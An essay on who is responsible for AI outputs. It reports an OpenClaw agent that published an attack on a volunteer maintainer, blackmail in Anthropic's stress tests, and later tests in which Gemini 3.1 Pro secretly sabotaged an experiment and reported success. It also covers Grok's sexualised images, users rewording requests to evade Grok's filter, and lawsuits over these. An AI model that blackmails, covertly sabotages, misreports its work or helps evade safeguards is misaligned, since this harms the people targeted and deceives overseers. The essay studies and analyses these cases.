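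**The deployer's account.** After six days, the agent's deployer came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the deployer describing the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an AI agent could contribute to scientific software. The deployer had told the agent to find projects, fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog often about its work. After that, most of the deployer's messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent mentioned a comment on its work, the deployer usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

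The deployer denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. In one line of the statement, the deployer literally admits to telling the agent what to say, but the surrounding lines suggest that a "not" is missing. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the deployer told it only that it "should act more professional". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the apology to Shambaugh was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

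OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a file called SOUL.md, which works like part of a system prompt. This one described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were to have strong opinions, push back against people or AI that tried to intimidate it, and champion free speech. A section headed "The Only Real Rule" began "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training, and no instruction to harm anyone.

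The agent could also edit the file, and OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to do so as it learns who it is. The deployer didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared or changed. The agent had also spent time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up some of its manner there.

Shambaugh thought it 75% likely that the agent had written and published the attack without anyone directing or approving it. He gave 20% to the possibility that the deployer had directed or approved it, and 5% to the possibility that a person posing as an AI agent had written it or prompted it by hand.

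There is good evidence that the agent was not a human impostor. Shambaugh reports in an earlier post that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. It also produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. But this is much weaker evidence that nobody directed the agent, because a person could have done so with one short message during those hours. Willison (2026) thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but noted how easy it is to prompt one to do it.

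Shambaugh has other reasons for doubting that the deployer directed it. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be surprising if the deployer wanted to cause trouble, and there was little reason to expect the post to spread so widely. But the deployer is anonymous, published no log of their messages, and had an obvious motive to play down their part. Odds of 75% to 20% seem reasonable, but they are one person's judgement.

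The 75% also covers two possibilities. The deployer may have written the combative lines in the file, or the agent may have added them while editing it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If the deployer wrote them, a person gave the agent a quarrelsome character and then neglected to watch it. So 75% is the probability that nobody asked for the attack, but even in that case a person's instructions may still have led to it.

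To find what caused the attack, we would need to restart the agent just before the rejection and change one thing at a time. We could delete "Don't stand down", have Shambaugh reject the code more gently, or have the deployer tell the agent to ask before publishing anything. This would be hard to do because the deployer had switched between models from several companies, and the file may have changed since. Even an exact rerun could mislead us. If deleting "Don't stand down" prevented the attack, we would blame the file, but the agent might have written that line itself, and we would have to go back to the start to find out why.

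The tool view explains much of this case. A person started the agent, gave it broad instructions and left it running for days after the attack. That person also told it to respond without asking, so nobody read the post before it went online, and the check that the tool view relies on was gone. But the published instructions didn't tell the agent to investigate a volunteer or publish an attack on him, and the file's one firm rule seems to forbid it.

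It is less clear whether the agent was pursuing a goal. Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into reversing his decision, and the rejection did block the agent's task. But many indignant posts online complain about unfair gatekeepers, and a model playing an outspoken programmer might produce one after any rejection. Rerunning the episode with a different reason for the rejection could help separate these explanations. If Shambaugh rejected the code because it failed a test, an agent trying to get its code accepted would fix the fault. An agent that wrote much the same attack anyway would probably be imitating a familiar kind of post.

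News coverage of the story contained another unrequested output. Ars Technica published quotations that Shambaugh had never written, and later admitted that AI had generated them. His website blocks AI programs, so he suspects that a model couldn't open the page and generated plausible quotes instead. The tool view fits this case much better, since a journalist could have checked the quotations against the blog before publishing them. The reporter apologised and took responsibility.

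### The blackmail tests

The previous year, researchers at Anthropic had tested AI agents in a fictional company. An agent with access to the company's emails learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. According to VentureBeat, leading models blackmailed the executive in 65% to 96% of runs when they faced both replacement and a conflict between their goal and the company's.

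Nobody in the scenario asked for blackmail, but the researchers were trying to elicit it. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, describes how they removed the alternatives. If a model emailed the chief executive instead, they added a line to the prompt saying that the chief executive was on a plane. They kept removing alternatives until the harmful option was the best remaining way to achieve the goal.

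*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares such research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those attempts impressed many people until the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk with AI. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit by pretending to be blind, but the paper points out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit.

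They argue that the blackmail scenario also encouraged the behaviour it was supposed to reveal, by ruling out other ways of reaching the goal and putting the model under strong pressure. It therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but is weak evidence of how often they would do so elsewhere. They also think that much of the alarm over studies of this kind comes from the menacing story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver between the two without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

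Lynch had already defended the tests in June 2025, the month before this criticism appeared. He said he wouldn't describe the researchers as having told the model to do the harmful thing, because it could always accept being replaced. Evan Hubinger, another of the researchers, responded in July that they had made it very clear that this was a stress test and not normal use. These are good defences of a stress test. An engineer who loads a bridge until it cracks learns something useful even if no lorry is that heavy, but doesn't learn how often bridges crack. Some coverage treated the blackmail rates as if they measured how often models blackmail people in normal use.

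The tracing test partly supports each side. Lynch's description suggests that the rate depended heavily on the prompt, since the researchers kept changing the prompt when models found harmless ways out of the scenario. But if the scenario fully explained the rate, changing the weights would make little difference.

Training can greatly change how a model behaves on the same tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) varied the training while keeping the tests the same. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced this only to 15%. When the training examples also explained why the AI behaved well, the rate fell to about 3%. The models they used had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the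 blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have learned about it from the web.

More surprisingly, 3 million tokens of conversations in which the AI only advised a user facing an ethical dilemma worked about as well as 85 million tokens of imitation tests, which had brought the rate down to about 1%. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

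Kutasov and colleagues think the original models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the character view and partly supports Summerfield and colleagues, because the fictional setting did affect the result. But a model that blackmails whenever its situation resembles a thriller would still be dangerous, because affairs and redundancies also happen in real offices.

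The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation. The wider problem may remain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on imitation tests, but Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

### Later tests

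By the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues had moved on to other scenarios, including one in which an AI agent worked on an experiment at a fictional AI company. Messages in the agent's workspace showed that it had objected to the experiment on ethical grounds and that the project's leader had overruled it. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs. In 11 of those, it did so secretly, for example by making changes that rendered the experiment ineffective and then reporting success.

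Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they nearly always told the team. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one run, and the remaining ten models never did so in 200 runs combined. With only 20 runs per model, an observed rate of 11 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no observed cases could still conceal its interference in up to about 16% of runs.

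Summerfield and colleagues' criticism applies here too, because the researchers wrote the messages that gave the agent its objection. They also developed the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may be unusually good at bringing out that model's failures. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini generated text suggesting that the scenario might be a test. Secret interference was only slightly more common in those runs (7 of 12) than in the others (4 of 8), too small a difference to show that suspicion of a test caused it. But all 12 models received the same history of objecting, so the history alone can't explain why only Gemini regularly hid what it did.

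In a second scenario, a founder closing down a company used an AI agent to mislead investors about a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered company records to hide evidence in 13 of 20 runs, usually because the founder had asked it to. In another run, after the founder had told it to stop taking actions, it warned the investors that the figures were unreliable. The tool view can explain the altered records as a person misusing an instrument, but the warning went against what the user wanted. The runs may have differed partly by chance and partly because another AI agent played the founder and didn't write the same messages each time.

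## What the writer of a prompt can fairly be blamed for

A user whose prompt leads to a bad result has helped to cause it, but causing it isn't enough to make the user deserve blame. Philosophers usually also require control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes one standard idea of control as the ability to do otherwise. By that standard users control every word they type, so most of the difficulty is in judging what they knew.

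The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with a man called John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he didn't know what he was doing, and that normally excuses him. The excuse fails if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he had thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread. Some philosophers would still excuse him unless he realised at the time that throwing it away was wrong. But most of us are less forgiving and would blame, for example, a babysitter who forgot about a child's allergy and served the wrong food.

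Philosophers also disagree about how precise a person's foresight has to be. On one view John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, and on another only that someone might get hurt. The second view seems better, since a drunk driver doesn't have to foresee which pedestrian the car will hit to be blamed. This matters for prompts because users can often predict that the model will make some mistakes, but rarely which ones.

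### A false citation

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio is trying to recover a tenant's deposit. She uses a research product that one company built on another company's model, and asks it for cases that support her client. She copies a case from the reply into a court filing, and the judge finds something wrong with it.

Suppose a lawyer in Ohio asks a model for a case but forgets to name her state, and the model gives her a real case from Texas that an Ohio court doesn't have to follow. She could have named the state, and any lawyer knows why it matters. She deserves most of the blame, although a company that sells to lawyers in fifty states should probably design its product to request the state.

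Most people seem to give weight to what a user requested. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rate the blame of the system and its user from 0 to 100. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the average blame rating was 87 for the user and 47 for the system. When the user had asked only for money and the system had chosen the method, the averages were 50 for the user and 74 for the system. The story stated who had chosen the method, but in real cases this is often disputed.

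Suppose the lawyer did name Ohio, but the case in her filing doesn't exist. Her prompt began "Find cases where", and "Which cases are there where" would have produced a real one. Different words would have prevented the error, but she had no reason to prefer them, so the knowledge condition isn't met. What counts as a reason can change as people learn more. For example, "Find a case that says the landlord must pay" assumes that one exists. If lawyers learn that such requests tend to produce invented cases, we can fairly expect them to ask first whether any case exists. That is a different question, so if they didn't ask it, the fault would lie partly in what they asked.

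Or perhaps the wording made no difference. A colleague sent exactly the same prompt that morning and got a real case, while she got an invented one by chance. Nobody picked that output, but she chose to file it without looking it up. Suppose 2% of the product's citations are false and the errors are independent. The chance that a filing with ten citations contains at least one false one is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

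If she has a rough idea of the error rate, she can predict that nearly one in five of her unchecked filings will contain a false citation, even though she can't predict which citation it will be. Looking up ten cases doesn't take long.

A lawyer who trusts a case invented by a language model is at fault for not checking it, whether the invention came from her wording or from chance. A better prompt wouldn't excuse that failure, and a clumsy prompt would have done no harm if she had looked the case up. So it usually makes more sense to blame her for trusting the citation than for prompting badly. If a colleague didn't check either but nothing went wrong, he was just as careless, though most people would blame him less. Philosophers call this moral luck and disagree about whether it should affect blame.

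The tenant would deserve less blame for the same mistake. Someone without legal training may be able to check that a case exists, but not whether it still applies or supports the claim. The Oxford participants had a similar problem when they had to choose among the conditions a chatbot suggested.

The deployer, the company that built the product, could have checked every citation against a database of real cases before showing it. It could also have measured how often the citations were false by running thousands of test questions in many wordings, which no single user can do. If it did neither and advertised reliable citations, it was at fault, and the lawyer's trust was more reasonable. The model's developer couldn't have foreseen this filing, but it could have foreseen that people would ask for citations, and it controlled the training. It has a better defence if it told deployers how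 often its model invents cases.

Blaming one party more doesn't require blaming another less. The deployer's failure to check doesn't make the lawyer any less careless. Yet people may divide blame as if there were a fixed amount of it. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study rated each party separately, so they could have blamed everyone fully. But when the story included a developer that had skipped security tests, they blamed the user less and the AI system about as much as before.

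Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places more responsibility on whoever receives an output, arguing that they are free to refuse it and so answer for accepting it. On this view, the owner of an AI agent answers for what the agent does with the model's text, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the service at all. The argument fits the lawyer better than the tenant, who may not be able to tell which outputs to refuse. Burgess also holds that agreeing to terms and conditions transfers responsibility for safe use to the user, while granting that people often agree "with only half a thought". Such an agreement is a weak reason for moral blame, whatever its legal effect.

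### The responsibility gap

In some cases nobody may have had enough control or knowledge to deserve blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would make such cases common. For ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between maker and operator. It specifies what the machine will do in normal use, which gives the operator control, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the machine as specified. Even a candle has an unwritten manual that everyone knows. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

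Matthias thought that this arrangement fails for a machine that keeps learning. In one example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building chose the outcome either. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible, and expected this gap in responsibility to widen because society was unlikely to give up these machines.

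Since a language model's weights stay fixed in use, its developer can't give quite the same excuse as the lift's manufacturer. But Matthias also pointed out that people can't read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests, and that a machine's surroundings have more influence on what it does as its maker loses control of it. Both points apply to language models, whose surroundings are the context.

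Prompt sensitivity and run-to-run variation strengthen the argument where users are concerned, because they make it impossible to write such a manual for prompts.

One reply is that there is no gap, because people who choose to use an unpredictable system answer for the risk. Someone who throws bricks off a roof is responsible for any harm the bricks do, even without being able to predict where they will land. Matthias anticipated parts of this reply. He wrote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but that this is a different point. He also argued that experts couldn't check every result, because some machines, such as a cancer test for remote areas, are meant for places without experts. He didn't think error rates helped, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake.

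These answers are less convincing for many uses of language models. The lawyer is an expert and could have checked. She can use an error rate to decide whether to rely on a citation unchecked, even though the rate doesn't guarantee that the citation is correct. Prompt sensitivity also supports holding users responsible. Once people know that rewording or repeating a question can change the answer, anyone who acts on a single answer in a serious matter should know that it might easily have been different. They can decide how much to rely on the answer to one wording, even if they can't foresee which wording will fail.

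Still, someone who takes a risk isn't always to blame for the result. Suppose a rural clinic with no pathologist tests a diagnostic model carefully, finds it better than anything else it could offer, and warns its patients about errors. A farmer gets a false cancer diagnosis from the model and sells the farm before a second test corrects the mistake. The clinic took a reasonable risk, and perhaps nobody deserves blame.

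A responsibility gap may be less troubling than it sounds. Matthias also describes a technician who loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does for other accidents through taxes and insurance. If we can accept that, the main problem with the gap is how often people will suffer such losses and who will pay for them, and the absence of a guilty person is a smaller problem.

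Another reply is that people can share responsibility or take it on. On Matthias's account, responsibility can mean owing an explanation when asked, or being a fair target of resentment or praise. Volunteering doesn't make someone a fair target of resentment, but the clinic can promise in advance to explain its decisions, correct its mistakes and compensate the patients it harms, and it can divide these duties with the model's developer. A company can also make amends and suffer a penalty, which a model can't do however well it reasons, according to an objection in the online discussion *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*

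*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) similarly treats the author of an AI-assisted work as the person who can defend it, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. The lawyer takes on this responsibility when she signs the filing. But doing so requires a real ability to do what one has promised and some freedom to decline. An employee who has to sign off on an AI agent's thousand changes to a program by the end of the day may have neither.

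### "You prompted it badly"

That employee could become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators switched off pumps that should have cooled the reactor, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct gauge for some of the cooling water, and the indirect reading was wrong. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

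In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which made the correct response seem wrong. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that kind. Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made mistakes, but objects to explanations that consider only those mistakes.

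Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, and it is also the case closest to prompt sensitivity. When a technician rapidly typed a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but indicated that it hadn't, so the technician gave further doses. The technician's input triggered the fault, but the blame went to the manufacturer's software. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry.

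Telling a user "You prompted it badly" creates a moral crumple zone when the bad result depended on chance or on an effect of wording that the user couldn't have foreseen, but not when the user left out a fact they knew was important. People often say it without finding out which of these happened, and a company can benefit from that. Users who blame themselves may not complain, so the company learns less about its product. Elish similarly warns that such beliefs can stop people from using their legal rights.

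"You should have checked" can have the same effect. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver seems to have been looking down, but people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs help, just as they are bad at reviewing hundreds of AI-written letters an hour. The lawyer doesn't have that excuse, because ten citations are few enough to check properly.

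*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that participants disagreed about who is to blame when a chatbot behaves manipulatively. Many blamed the company, some blamed the model, and others blamed users who "just blindly trust" it.

Blaming the model can end up increasing the user's share of the fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for accidental harms among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. Three participants who had divided the fault identically in one case, with 15% going to the AI system, reassigned that 15% differently.

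| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| One spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| One moved fault away from the deployer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the deployer should take on all of the AI system's fault, some of that fault went to the wrong party in 71 of 97 judgements (73%). If it is fair to spread the fault proportionally, this happened in 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of misplaced blame because the higher one depends on a disputed view of deployers' responsibility.

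One participant assigned 90% of the fault for a leaked manuscript to the user, for "improperly prompting the AI system", and 10% to the deployer, for not realising that many people don't know how to prompt. The participant later raised the deployer's share to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to think the manuscript would be safe. The researchers had just explained a rule under which 51% could make the deployer liable for the whole loss, so the participant may have made this assumption to reach that result. It was still relevant, because what a company tells its users affects what they can foresee.

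### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that users deserve less credit for a model's good results than blame for its bad ones. Carelessness is enough to deserve blame, but credit takes effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who types one line and publishes the resulting article after a quick look deserves blame if it misleads people, but little credit if it helps them. If a model's output were only as good as its user, the user should get as much credit for a good result as blame for a bad one.

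Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested whether the public agrees in a study of 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, generated it from short prompts with an ordinary language model, or used a model with extra training on Robin's earlier writing. In each case, Robin then skimmed the post and put it online. The post was either very helpful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the effect of using the ordinary model instead of writing by hand.

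| | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher (could be chance) |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower (could be chance) |

In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the comparison with writing by hand. In the other three countries, Robin clearly got less credit when using the model, but not clearly less blame. When the model was trained on Robin's own writing, however, credit was not reliably lower than for writing by hand, so people seem to give credit for past effort. Earp and colleagues found that blame ratings were higher than credit ratings overall, but they caution that the two scales may not be comparable.

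Robin skimmed the post in every version, so the results don't show how people would judge a careful user who was unlucky with a synonym. They also don't show whether a long and skilful prompt would have earned more credit. But they suggest that people don't hold the tool view consistently. People treat the post as the user's own when it does harm, but as partly the machine's when it does good.

The programmer Johanna Larsson argues for treating credit and blame the same way. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Larsson describes getting into the habit of saying things like "the agent added this function", which gave the agent the blame for any faults as well as the credit. Larsson now compares this to saying that the toaster made the toast, and thinks that people who share a model's output should take responsibility for it, good or bad. This is a sensible rule among colleagues,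 who need to know whom to ask about a mistake. It works less well as an account of what people deserve, because someone can take responsibility for a result without having had the skill to produce it or been able to foresee its faults.

### When the prompt is missing

To find out whether the false citation came from what the lawyer asked, how she worded it or chance, an investigator could rerun her prompt many times and change one thing at a time, as in the example of the hotel's chatbot. The investigator would need her exact prompt, the rest of the context, the settings and the same version of the model.

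Often nobody has all of this, because users delete conversations, deployers keep system prompts private, and developers replace old models. The lawyer may remember naming Ohio when she didn't. The company can suggest that she asked badly, and without the record she can't show otherwise.

The same problem arose when an AI agent attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Commenting on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog post about the attack, *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg wrote that we don't know the agent was autonomous "unless we see the prompt". Feenberg added that the human is responsible either way. That may be true, but the prompt would still affect how much blame the person deserves, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one.

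Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that academic authors submit their prompts and the resulting text as an appendix. They did this themselves after using ChatGPT to brainstorm. But *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) points out that workers have little reason to be honest about using AI when disclosing it would earn them less credit, and that detailed records could also let employers monitor them. So people who are pleased with a result have a reason to hide how they got it. The prompt is the best evidence of whether the user asked for the wrong thing, but it may be gone if someone finds a serious mistake in the result a year later.

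## How courts, laws and companies divide responsibility

Even if philosophers conclude that nobody deserves blame for a harm, a court still has to decide whether somebody must pay for it or stop it from happening again. Liability doesn't always require blame. In many countries, a manufacturer that took every reasonable care still owes compensation if its kettle explodes. The law can also hold several parties liable for the same harm, so showing that a user is responsible doesn't clear the company that made the model.

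### Grok and the pen

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X began letting people use xAI's chatbot Grok to edit images that others had posted. Many users asked it to undress women in photographs, and some asked it to do the same to children. Grok posted the results publicly.

In early January, someone posting as DogeDesigner wrote that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen: "A pen doesn't decide what gets written. The person holding it does." The post added that with Grok too, "what you get depends a lot on what you put in". According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Warns Users Of Grok AI Against Creating Illegal Content*, Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team then extended this warning to anyone "using or prompting" Grok.

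The comparison to a pen repeats the argument from prompts by moving directly from what causes an output to who is responsible for it. Grok did not start making these images unasked, and on 14 January Musk wrote that it generates images "only according to user requests" (Tom's Guide, *I'm not aware of it*, 2026). But in the same post he wrote that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, which a pen cannot do. If the company can make Grok refuse, it has some control over what users get.

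Salvaggio (2026), in *Why Musk is Culpable in Grok's Undressing Disaster*, lists other points where a company controls the images its model generates. The company selects the training data, writes the system prompt, can rewrite the user's request before the model receives it, and can check the image before anyone sees it. Photoshop's maker also makes some design choices, but unlike Grok, which posted the images from its own account, Photoshop doesn't publish what its users produce.

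### Three million images in 11 days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65% as sexualised (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*). Grok generated about 4.6 million images in that period, so the same share gives a total of about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone.

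The group's definition of "sexualised", which includes pictures of people in swimwear, matters more than the sampling error. The estimate also doesn't show how many of the 3 million pictures depicted real people who had not consented. The New York Times counted only images of women and reported at least 1.8 million in nine days.

The Times also found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Musk had drawn attention to the feature on 31 December by sharing an edited picture of himself in a bikini. The number fell sharply after X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 January. People's wish to make such images probably didn't change that much in so short a time. A user still had to request each image, but decisions by X, xAI and Musk greatly affected how many people did.

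### xAI sues a user

In July 2026, xAI sued a user, Terry Harwood, to hold him responsible for images he allegedly made with Grok. Police had arrested Harwood, a South Carolina man, earlier that year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of adults and minors into sexual images. In its complaint, the company describes Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026).

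xAI alleges that Grok refused Harwood's requests and that he kept altering them to get round its safeguards. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026) observes that this moves responsibility from the system to the person at the keyboard. If the allegations are true, he deserves severe blame. Unlike a user caught out by an unlucky synonym, someone who rewords a forbidden request until it works is trying to get exactly that output.

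This doesn't clear the company, because only the company can improve the filter that blocks forbidden requests. If a filter stops 99% of a million such requests, 10,000 still get through. Each user who sent one may be fully to blame, but a better filter would have stopped more of them. Reports of the January images also describe people who simply asked, so we can infer little about most of them from Harwood's alleged persistence.

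xAI wants damages, a permanent ban, and payment from Harwood for its losses if his alleged victims sue the company. It also cited its record of enforcement. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, gives the figures as 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, and at least 244 arrests. Oregon has since alleged that more than 90% of xAI's reports initially lacked basic information that police needed.

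### The Amsterdam ruling

A Dutch court rejected the argument that users' prompts excuse xAI. Offlimits, an organisation that fights online abuse, asked the court to order xAI and X to stop Grok from undressing people in images without their consent and from producing child sexual abuse material. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), xAI argued that it could not prevent all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

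The companies said they had added effective safeguards in January. In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge found a tension in their case, because they claimed both that their safeguards made abusive images of children impossible and that no safeguard could be completely reliable. Offlimits had also generated a sexualised video of a real person on 9 March, three days after the companies' lawyers denied that Grok allowed such things. The lawyers then asked Offlimits for the exact prompts so that the companies could investigate.

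On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Offlimits. It held that X and xAI must prevent unlawful outputs even though other people write the prompts (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). It set a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobeying, up to €10 million. This interim order was meant to prevent further harm, so it didn't award damages, and it left open what users might owe.

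Most laws against such images penalise the people who make them, Fortune (2026) notes, but Minnesota's penalises developers. It bans apps and websites that can produce realistic nude images of identifiable people, and a developer can be fined $500,000 each time a user generates one. xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that it restricted free speech. Engadget's *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to block the law before it took effect on 1 August. An appeals court later accepted the free speech argument and provisionally suspended the law, according to Kosmo's *Musk siegt vor Gericht* (2026). The suspension doesn't establish that users alone are responsible, because it rests on free speech.

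### Jess Asato's claim

In June 2026, the British MP Jess Asato sued xAI at the High Court in London for misusing her private information and breaking data protection law. She says users had Grok make sexualised images of her in January, including a video showing preparations for an assault on her. Stanciuc (2026), in *A UK MP’s lawsuit could decide whether xAI answers*, describes the case as a question of whether the author of the images is the user or the company that built Grok.

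SpaceX bought xAI in February and renamed the business SpaceX Super Intelligence in October. In a defence dated 29 October, the company argued that it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It may have chosen this wording because data protection law puts most duties on whoever determines why and how personal data are processed. The company also argued that reasonable people would see that the images still available were fictitious, so Asato could not expect privacy in them. It said it had removed images that broke its terms, including the video.

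Asato replied that the company was taking contradictory positions. She said it admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details" and published the results from an account it controls, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's AI subsidiary rejects liability in UK lawmaker’s lawsuit*.

Both statements could be true, because what a user types may differ from what reaches the image generator, as it did for some participants in the experiment by Jahani and colleagues. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a politician at the beach, and the company's software adds a description of what she is wearing. The user chose the person and the place, but the clothes came from the software. If the user had specified the clothes, the rewriting would matter much less. To tell which happened, the court would need to compare the original requests with the rewritten ones.

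Asato also relies on the system prompt. According to wallstreet-online's *Musk-KI vor Gericht* (2026), her lawyers cite instructions that told Grok not to help with clearly criminal activities but placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. A system prompt like that makes a refusal less likely, even though it doesn't request a picture of any particular person. She wants damages and an order for permanent technical measures to stop Grok from making such images of her. The company denies that she is entitled to the order.

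The High Court may not have to decide who made the images. If it accepts that obviously fictitious pictures can't breach privacy, part of her claim would fail regardless of who supplied the details.

### Virginia and Oregon

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon became the first US states to sue over Grok's images. Both rely on consumer protection law and allege that Musk's AI companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

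These claims concern what the companies promised and sold, so the states may not need to prove who mainly caused each image. A firm that advertises a lock it knows doesn't work has deceived its customers, even if someone else commits the burglary.

Virginia alleges that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature", because the companies made money from the images. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026) reports that the state's investigators found that Grok sometimes told users how to evade its restrictions. If so, the company could hardly blame only the users who evaded them. The company says it acted promptly to strengthen its protections, and that sexual images of minors or of real people who haven't consented have no place in Grok.

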